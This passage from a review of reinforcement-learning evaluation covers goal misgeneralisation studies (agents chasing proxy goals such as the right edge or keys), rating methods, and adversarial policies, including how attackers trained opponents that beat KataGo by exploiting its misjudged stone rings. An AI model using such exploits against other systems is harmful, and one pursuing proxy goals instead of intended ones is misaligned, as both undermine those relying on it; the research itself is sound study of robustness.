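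Finally, "simpler" means simpler for people. Blüml and colleagues defined a simplification as a change that leaves human scores no worse, and they measured those scores rather than relying on intuition. This makes the claim testable, but it doesn't show that the altered game is easier for a neural network. Training new agents on each variation would help test that. If they learned it faster than the original, the variation would be easier for agents too, and the old agents' failure would have to come from what they had learned. The researchers also concede that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop in performance hard to interpret. They warn that developers may eventually fit agents to HackAtari's particular edits, a risk similar to test questions leaking into a language model's training data.

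### Certificates of generalisation

Running an agent on many new levels shows how often it fails, but not where in an episode it starts to go wrong. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) proposes scoring each step of the attempt. The method applies to orderly families of tasks in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid unsafe places. For example, a car drives round an obstacle to a parking spot, and each new task shifts the start, the spot or both by a fixed distance.

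A *certificate* is a function C(s, i) that gives a number to every state s in task i. The researchers start from demonstrations, which are example routes through the first few tasks. The function must meet four conditions:

1. C is zero or more at every safe state on a demonstration.
2. C falls by more than some fixed amount ε at every step until the goal.
3. C at the goal of one task is higher than C at the start of the next task.
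4. C is negative at every unsafe state.

Suppose an agent must walk from square 4 of a corridor to a coin on square 10 in the first task, and from square 5 to a coin on square 11 in the second. A pit lies off the route. Let C be −1 in the pit. Elsewhere, let C be the distance to the coin plus 10 in the first task, so that it falls from 16 to 10 along the route, and the distance plus 3 in the second, so that it falls from 9 to 3. With ε = 0.5, all four conditions hold. If the agent steps away from the coin at the start of the second task, C rises from 9 to 10, so the evaluator knows which step to examine.

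The conditions guarantee that every demonstration succeeds. In the second task, C starts at 9, falls by more than 0.5 at each step and cannot go below 0 before the goal, so the demonstration must reach the coin within 18 steps. It also cannot pass through the pit, where C would be negative. The paper proves this guarantee as a theorem, but only for the demonstrations, not for the agent under test.

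Subramanian and colleagues evaluate an agent by running it on later tasks in the family and counting the states at which it breaks a condition. A lower percentage of violations is supposed to mean better generalisation. They tested ten algorithms on simulated cars and robot arms, with ten runs each. Agents learned from 4 or 5 tasks and were then tested on 6 or 15 new ones. Algorithms with fewer violations solved more of the new tasks. Most algorithms did badly when there were obstacles.

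This agreement is partly automatic, because once the agent hits an obstacle, every later step counts as a violation and raises the percentage. The researchers also trained the certificate, a neural network, to satisfy the four conditions, but nobody verified that it does. It learns from the early tasks, so it must itself generalise to give sensible values on the later ones.

The theory assumes that each action has only one possible result and that an agent can never leave an unsafe state. The method also needs examples of routes that end in a crash and a planner that can produce good demonstrations. The method is better suited to a car in a simulated car park than to a game of Ms Pac-Man, where "progress" has no obvious definition and the researcher may have no reliable expert to copy.

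Subramanian and colleagues justify their method partly by the effort that brute-force testing takes, but they do not measure whether their method takes less. Their agents still had to attempt every one of the 6 or 15 new tasks, and the method also required collecting demonstrations and training the certificate. Brute force was therefore less work in these experiments for simply counting successes. The certificate could save effort if violations on a few tasks predicted success on many others. Checking this would require testing the predictions on tasks that were not used to count violations.

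## Testing which goal an agent has learned

An agent that scores badly on a new level may lack the skill to complete it, or it may be competently pursuing the wrong goal. Training reward often can't show in advance which goal the agent has learned, because two goals can call for the same actions in every training situation, as moving right and seeking the coin do in the corridor. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to build a setting where the goals call for different actions, place the agent in it without further training, and watch what it does.

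### Capability failures and goal failures

Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralisation* as a failure in a new environment where the agent still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different reward from the one used in training. They call the training reward the "intended objective" and the one the agent appears to pursue the "behavioural objective". In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer does anything sensible.

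*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in the same agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, usually by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered round the obstacles and followed the bot, and it kept receiving penalties even though its observations included its past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

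Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little extra tuning. If an agent ran past a displaced coin and could not quickly learn to fetch one, they would call this a capability failure. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one failure can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that predicts the results of its actions with one learned model and rates those results with another. Better predictions should make the agent more competent, but they also help it reach the wrong outcome if its ratings are wrong.

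An evaluator also needs to know what training rewarded. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on shoplifting. This could be goal misgeneralisation if training had mostly taught the model to give informative answers to harmless questions. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the model was doing what its training had encouraged.

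### Goal-directed agents and mere devices

Whether an agent "acts capably" and "appears to pursue" something is partly a matter of judgement. To make the definition exact, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. One treats it as goal-directed, choosing actions to reach some goal. The other treats it as a *device*, which follows a fixed rule from observations to actions. Each explanation gives the path τ a probability, averaged over the possible goals R or rules d:

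p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

The agent misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and p_agent is higher than p_device, on average, over its test paths.

Suppose an agent takes a direct 20-step route through a maze of 100 squares to the top right corner, although the cheese is elsewhere. Assume that each square is equally likely to be the goal and that a goal-directed agent takes the correct step 90% of the time. The corner then contributes 1/100 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.0012 to p_agent. A device that reacts only to the square in front of it can't distinguish one junction from another. If no such rule predicts the steps with more than 50% accuracy, p_device is at most 0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001, so the goal-directed explanation fits the route much better.

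The result would be different in a bare corridor of 100 squares, where the rule "step right", followed 90% of the time, predicts the path as well as any goal does. If this is one of four equally likely rules, it adds 1/4 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.03 to the probability of the path under the device explanation, so that explanation is better supported. The result therefore depends on the environment and on which goals and rules the evaluator considers.

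Langosco and colleagues tried the method on four kinds of path through a 20 × 20 grid. The table gives −log p for each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit.

| Path | Goal-directed | Device | Probability of being goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
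| Random steps, unless the path meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies all four paths correctly, but the researchers generated them with simple scripts instead of taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that a sensible set of possible goals is hard to choose and that the calculation soon becomes unmanageable in large environments. In their video-game experiments, they relied on watching the agents and counting outcomes.

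### Coins, corners and keys

In the best-known of these experiments, Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random reachable places, the agents ran past it.

This failure is hard to measure because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) described a similar experiment, but compared their trained agent with a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for the crude policy. That small lead could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters rather than from seeking coins. Shah and colleagues made a more direct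 check by hiding the coin from the trained agent, and its reward was nearly the same as when the coin was visible.

Agents missed the coin much less often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a simulated mouse, to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the agent kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. These agents still relied on the location unless the region was quite large.

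An agent that ignores the intended goal may behave in a way that fits several other goals. In CoinRun, the coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent might have been moving right or looking for the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This rules out the wall as its destination, but the agent could still have been trying to get as far as possible from the start. PPO trains a *critic* alongside the policy to estimate future reward. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

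In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its on-screen inventory.

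An agent can also learn a goal that is only partly wrong. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, apples earned a reward, monsters caused a penalty, and shields protected against monsters. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but it still collected some apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples don't show how common it is.

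### Yellow gem or red line?

Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the experiment and found that the choice was often unfair because the agent couldn't see one of the objects. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, clearly visible objects and pure colours, and trained more than 1,000 agents.

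They also checked how often an agent stepped on an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

In the simpler mazes, most of the first 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line and others chose the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed used for training.

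The likely explanation is how the image encodes colour. The network receives three grids of numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, and pure yellow appears in both the red and the green grids. Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line using only the green grid. Against a black background, a red line is invisible in that grid, so the agent goes to the yellow gem. A green line looks just like the yellow line did in training, so the agent may choose it over the gem. An agent that uses only the red grid would do the opposite. An apparent preference for colour may therefore depend on which grid the agent happened to use.

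With black backgrounds, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. This choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so the colour grids explain much of the behaviour but not all. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained agents on a red line, which appears only in the red grid, and offered them a yellow line and a red gem, which both appear in that grid. About half the agents pursued each object, and the researchers could not explain this split.

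A study can miss a rare preference if it trains too few agents. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If about one agent in 512 behaves this way, a study with 100 training runs has an 18% chance of producing at least one.

### Turning choices into preference scores

Testing one pair of objects reveals little about an agent's wider preferences, so Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many pairs. They trained 12 agents, each to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, in random 8 × 8 mazes. They then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that was new to the agents. They recorded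 which object the agent reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

They turned these choices into scores with the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings. If V is an object's score, the chance that an agent chooses object A over object B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If an agent chooses A over B 76% of the time, A scores about 200 points more than B. If it also chooses B over C 76% of the time, A should score about 400 points more than C, and the formula predicts that the agent will choose A over C 91% of the time. "Neither" counts as a third competitor, with a score of 0. If an agent reaches A in 60 episodes, B in 20 and neither in 20, then A beats each of the other two 75% of the time, and B ties with "neither".

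To test the scores, Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. The scores correctly identified the object that the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The 89.73% figure is an average over about 300 agents, including some trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze, and it excludes pairs where the two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. The agents' choices were therefore mostly consistent, and 24 scores per agent summarise them well.

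A consistent ranking doesn't prove that an agent has goals in any deeper sense, because a reflex to approach whichever object looks most like a cross would also produce one. An evaluator could tell a reflex from a goal by using a setting where approaching the object doesn't help the agent reach it, as happened by accident with the pictures of keys. The difference hardly matters for predicting choices in similar mazes. It matters more in unfamiliar settings, where an agent that plans might find a new route to its goal and an agent acting on reflex would not. Behaviour may not settle the question, which is one reason researchers also look for goals in the internal activity of maze agents.

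Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, the opposite of the yellow gem result. Brown and Young used a different network and drew each object in a 16 × 16 pixel square, whereas objects in the largest original mazes could be as small as a few pixels. Neither result therefore supports a general rule about whether colour or shape influences agents more.

### How earlier training affects later preferences

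Brown and Young found that agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. They explain this with a model called *latent policy gradients*, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on a goal raises the values of its colour and shape until their sum reaches a fixed level, and the values of more noticeable features rise faster.

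In a simplified example, all values start at 0, the fixed level is 4, and the value of "cross" rises three times as fast as that of "red" or "diamond".

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

In the third row, the red diamond starts the second stage with a value of 1, because the agent already values red. It needs another 3 points, which red and diamond share equally. The value of cross stays at 3 because the second stage never changes it. Diamond reaches only 1.5, less than it would have if the agent had trained on the red diamond alone, because red already supplies part of the total. Reversing the order of the stages leaves cross at 1.5 instead of 3. Brown and Young saw all these effects in their agents.

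The model predicts that an agent chooses each option with probability proportional to its weight, which is e^value for an object and 1 for "neither". Suppose the agent in the third row has to choose between a red diamond, with a value of 4, and a blue cross, with a value of 3. It should choose the diamond 72% of the time and the cross 27% of the time. An agent trained only on the red diamond should choose the cross 2% of the time.

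The full model also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. It uses 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. The table shows how well versions of the model predicted the behavior of agents whose training histories were not used for fitting. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly.

| Prediction method | Average error |
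|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 |
| Ignoring the order of training | 0.155 |
| Using only the last training stage | 0.207 |
| Equal chances for all three outcomes | 0.368 |

Earlier training clearly matters, but knowing its order makes the predictions only slightly more accurate. The study used one type of network and one training run for each history. Since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the random seed can change an agent's preferences, some differences between individual agents may be due to chance.

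### Searching for levels that separate the goals

In most of these tests, the researchers had to guess which goals the agent might have confused. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied training methods that look for revealing levels without knowing the wrong goal in advance. These methods use *regret*, the gap between the best possible expected return on a level and the agent's own:

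regret = best expected return − agent's expected return

An agent that always goes to the top left corner of a maze has no regret when the cheese is there, but it can have a lot when the cheese is elsewhere.

Ordinary training optimises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. The researchers proved that this can leave a wrong goal in place if the levels that would expose it are rare. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could still produce it. If 90% of levels in later use have the cheese elsewhere, and the agent loses more than 0.8 on each, its average return will be more than 0.72 below the best. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

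*Minimax regret* training instead tries to minimise the agent's regret on the levels where it is highest. An adversary chooses those levels for the agent to train on. An ideal agent has zero regret on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within 0.01 of this minimum, the agent's average return must be within 0.01 of the best possible on any mix of the allowed levels. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about a level, that training can include every level the agent may later face, and that the reward is correct on all of them. The guarantee is weaker when some information is hidden from the agent.

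Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, and in the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. They varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the wrong one. They also scored the agents on the wrong goal, because a high score there shows that an agent is still competent. Ordinary training produced agents with the wrong goal until the levels that separated the two goals made up about 10% of training in the corner and chest tasks, or about 1% in the dish task. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every task.

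The regret-based methods usually needed fewer levels that separate the goals than ordinary training did. PLR⊥ stores levels with high estimated regret and trains on them again. ACCEL also makes edited copies of them. In the corner task, when only 1% of training levels separated the goals, every regret-based version tested learned the intended goal, while ordinary training failed.

These methods still had trouble when levels that separated the goals were extremely rare. PLR⊥ cannot replay a level it has never drawn, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into one that separated the goals. When ACCEL was allowed edits that could do this, it could learn the intended goal even if the original training mix had no such levels.

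Regret was also hard to estimate, because the best possible return on a level is usually unknown. A practical substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. In the chest task, agents rarely achieved high returns by chance on the levels that mattered, so their regret on those levels looked smaller than it was. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers calculated the best return exactly, which is possible in a small grid world, ACCEL worked well in all three tasks, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

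## Evaluating agents against other players

When an agent plays against other players, its return depends on who they are. A Go program that wins 90% of its games may be very strong, or it may have played only beginners. There is no fixed scale like the one in a small grid world, where researchers can calculate the best possible return and measure how far an agent falls short of it. Evaluators therefore have to choose the opponents and then find a way to combine the results.

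### Elo ratings and cycles

The usual way to combine results is the Elo system from chess, which Brown and Young borrowed to score an agent's choices between objects. Here each player has one rating, and the same formula turns the gap between two ratings into a predicted chance of winning, such as 50% for equals and 91% for a player who is 400 points ahead. After each game, a player's rating changes by

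K × (result − predicted chance of winning)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is usually 16 or 32. With K = 32, a player who beats an equal gains 16 points, and one who beats an opponent rated 400 points higher gains 29.

A single number per player can only describe a ranking in which anyone who should beat the player above you should also beat you. Suppose that A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time. Each player wins 90% of the time against one opponent and 10% against the other, so each wins half its games overall. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proved that Elo ratings settle when every player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In this example, that happens when all three ratings are equal, so Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning for each player in every match. Each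 prediction is off by 40 percentage points, and more games would not correct it.

A second problem is that adding copies of a player can change the other players' ratings. If someone enters a copy of C, B gains another opponent it usually beats, while A gains another it usually loses to. When every pair plays equally often, B's rating settles about 144 points above A's. Elo then predicts that B will beat A 70% of the time, although B still loses 90% of their games.

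Cycles also occur between real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted ratings to eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. These were an older program called Zen and two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network and the other a policy network. The table gives the first-named program's chance of winning.

| Match | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
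| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Multidimensional Elo, which the team proposed as a remedy, gives each player two extra numbers, x and y, and adds xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ to the rescaled difference in ratings. This term can favour A over B, B over C and C over A at the same time. It improves the predictions, but *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that copies of an agent can still distort the ratings.

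### Nash averaging and α-Rank

Balduzzi and colleagues designed *Nash averaging* to ignore copies. It takes a table of win rates and works in three steps:

1. Convert each win rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 90% win rate becomes 2.2, 50% becomes 0 and 10% becomes −2.2.
2. Find a mixture of agents that no other mixture can beat on average, which is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
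3. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

In the three-player cycle, each agent has a weight of 1/3 and a score of 0. If a copy of C is added, C and its copy each get a weight of 1/6, and every score stays at 0. If one agent beats all the others, it has all the weight, and the others' scores depend only on their results against it.

The method also works for agents and tasks, with one side choosing a mixture of agents and the other choosing the hardest mixture of tasks. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, the human player tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that the benchmark is biased towards games that suit current agents. The tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because every agent with weight in the equilibrium automatically gets the same score. It shows that no program outscored the human on one mixture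 of games.

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that that mixture may contain only a few games. The user also cannot give important tasks more weight. A tiny change in the results can change the weights sharply. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, it moves one agent's weight from 1/2 to 1. Nash averaging is limited to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) reports that an earlier extension to other games lost the guaranteed protection against copies, and proposes a rating that keeps it.

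*α-Rank* (2019) handles games with any number of players, including games in which their interests partly coincide. It uses a table of each player's average payoff for every combination of strategies. The simplest version models a population whose members all use the same strategy. Occasionally one member tries a different strategy, which is more likely to take over the population if it earns more against the current one. The parameter α controls how much the payoffs affect that likelihood. A strategy's score is the share of time the population would spend using it in the long run, which is 0.33 each for rock, paper and scissors.

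Adding a copy of a strategy can change these scores. With a second C in the cycle and α very large, a population of A has two possible invaders and is replaced twice as fast. A's score falls to 0.2, each copy of C also gets 0.2, and B ranks first with 0.4. The payoff table can also be hard to fill in. A four-player game with ten strategies per player has 10,000 combinations, and *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that evaluators rarely know the true payoffs and have to estimate them from sampled games.

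### The worst possible opponent

All these ratings depend on which opponents took part. *Exploitability* instead measures how an agent does against the opponent best suited to beating it:

exploitability of π = (highest average payoff any opponent can get against π) − v

Here v is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always plays paper wins 50% of games and loses 25%, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

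In a large game, finding the best response exactly would require searching the entire tree of possible positions. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposes training an opponent instead. The evaluator freezes the agent, treats it as part of the environment, and uses reinforcement learning to train a new agent to beat it. The new agent's results give only a lower bound on the original agent's exploitability, because better training might have found a stronger response. If training in the example stopped at an opponent that chose equally between paper and rock, the evaluator would measure 0.125, half the true value. The method can therefore prove that an agent has a weakness, but not that it has none, since the new agent may have failed because it was poorly trained.

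Some games make this estimate harder to interpret. *GARIP* (2026), which trains a fresh opponent against each frozen policy, warns that an agent can look robust by being passive. Board games don't have this problem because every game has to end with a result.

### Winning by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots this way. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps through *self-play*, in which agents train against current or past versions of each other. The team then stopped the runner's training and trained a new blocker against it with PPO for 20 million steps. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the original. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in contorted positions while the runner fell over without being touched.

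To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner by fixing that part of its observations at a typical starting position. The table shows how often the blocker won.

| Runner | Original blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Does not see the blocker | 78% | about 1% |

The runner did better when it could see a normal opponent, but it fell when it could see the adversary. The adversary therefore won mainly by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking it. An unfamiliar sight alone wasn't enough to defeat the runner, because blockers that moved randomly or lay still won less than 1% of games.

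The attack worked better in some settings than in others. In sumo wrestling, where falling over loses the match, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It did very well against one of three victims but worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. It also won much less often when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, possibly because the victims observed fewer joints that the adversary could control.

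Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The team then attacked the retrained runner and found a new adversary that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner.

### How an amateur beat KataGo

The humanoid robots were clumsy, so their weaknesses might have come from limited skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and capture an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned through self-play. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

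The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. They trained their adversary against weaker versions of KataGo first, then against stronger ones with more search. The first successful adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When the attackers stopped KataGo from passing early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

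Repeating the training against the protected version produced a different attack, which also worked with the protection switched off. The new adversary used 600 visits per move. The table shows its results against the unprotected version.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

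*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it uses 4,096 search visits per move. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary's win rate at that setting is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 84%, but the extra search clearly did not remove KataGo's weakness.

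The adversary plays poor Go. *Human games*, a page of the project's game records, describes how Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The novice beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice. A single Elo rating per player cannot represent this kind of cycle.

KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe even when the adversary is about to capture it. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

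KataGo's developer, David Wu, offered an explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later experiments. Races to capture large groups vary enormously. Self-play covers the ordinary ones reasonably well, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from ordinary races does not carry over well enough to races involving rings. Testing KataGo on positions from its own games would therefore seldom reveal the problem.

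People can exploit the weakness without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, studied how the adversary played and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the same strategy to beat several other leading Go programs.

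### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's official training began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of practice games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against updated versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

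Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The new program reached the level of top human players. The table shows how adversaries trained against each defence did.

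| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, last adversary from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
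| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. FAR.AI, which ran the study, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. But the last adversary from the nine rounds used only 26% as much computation as the program it attacked. The vision transformer also lost, so the convolutional network can't be the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which an agent only meets opponents that share its blind spots.

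The gift attack exposed a separate mistake. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Wu found that changing this rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never matters in normal games.

*ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers and greatly reduced the success rate of the ring attack, which had averaged 70%. However, that result concerns an existing adversary, and Tseng and colleagues found that it is easy to defend against a fixed attack but that new adversaries break defences. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie still said that people can beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, as 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He believed that he would have beaten AlphaGo in their 2017 match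 if he had known the trick.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that Go programs are probably not superhuman, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. The nine-stone games support this view, since Pelrine won without luck or a computer's help, and KataGo lost from positions that any professional would have won. A person who fell for the trick once could learn to avoid it, because the defence is easy to explain to a novice. KataGo had to be retrained, and it still lost to variations that human players find no harder to defend against.

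KataGo still beats human players who play normally, and the adversary's victories do not show that anyone has become better at Go. People had used KataGo since 2019 without finding the weakness. Finding it took an adversary trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and unlimited games against a fixed version of KataGo. Nobody can play millions of games against a professional whose play never changes, so it is unknown whether human experts have similar weaknesses.

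A match in July 2026 gives some idea of how much stronger KataGo is than top professionals in more conventional play. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo won a series against it. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game and won the second by protecting his early lead. A leading professional evidently needed a head start to win, though three games under unequal conditions can't measure the gap precisely.

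Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". This seems the fairest description, though the average depends on the opponents. Now that the attack is public, KataGo's win rate against people who have studied the attack may be far lower than its rating suggests. This hardly matters for analysing ordinary games, but it would matter a lot if opponents had something to gain from beating KataGo.

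### Cooperating with new partners

In a cooperative game, the worst possible partner sabotages the team, so searching for one reveals little. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore searches only for rational partners, whose behaviour would make sense with some teammate. A more common test is *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Researchers compare the result with the self-play score, which an agent gets when playing with a copy of itself.

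Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, shows why the two can differ. Players must lay down cards of each colour in order, but each sees everyone's cards except their own and has to rely on hints. Agents that train together can develop a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which the hint "blue" means "play the first card from the left". A new partner would probably take it as information about colour.

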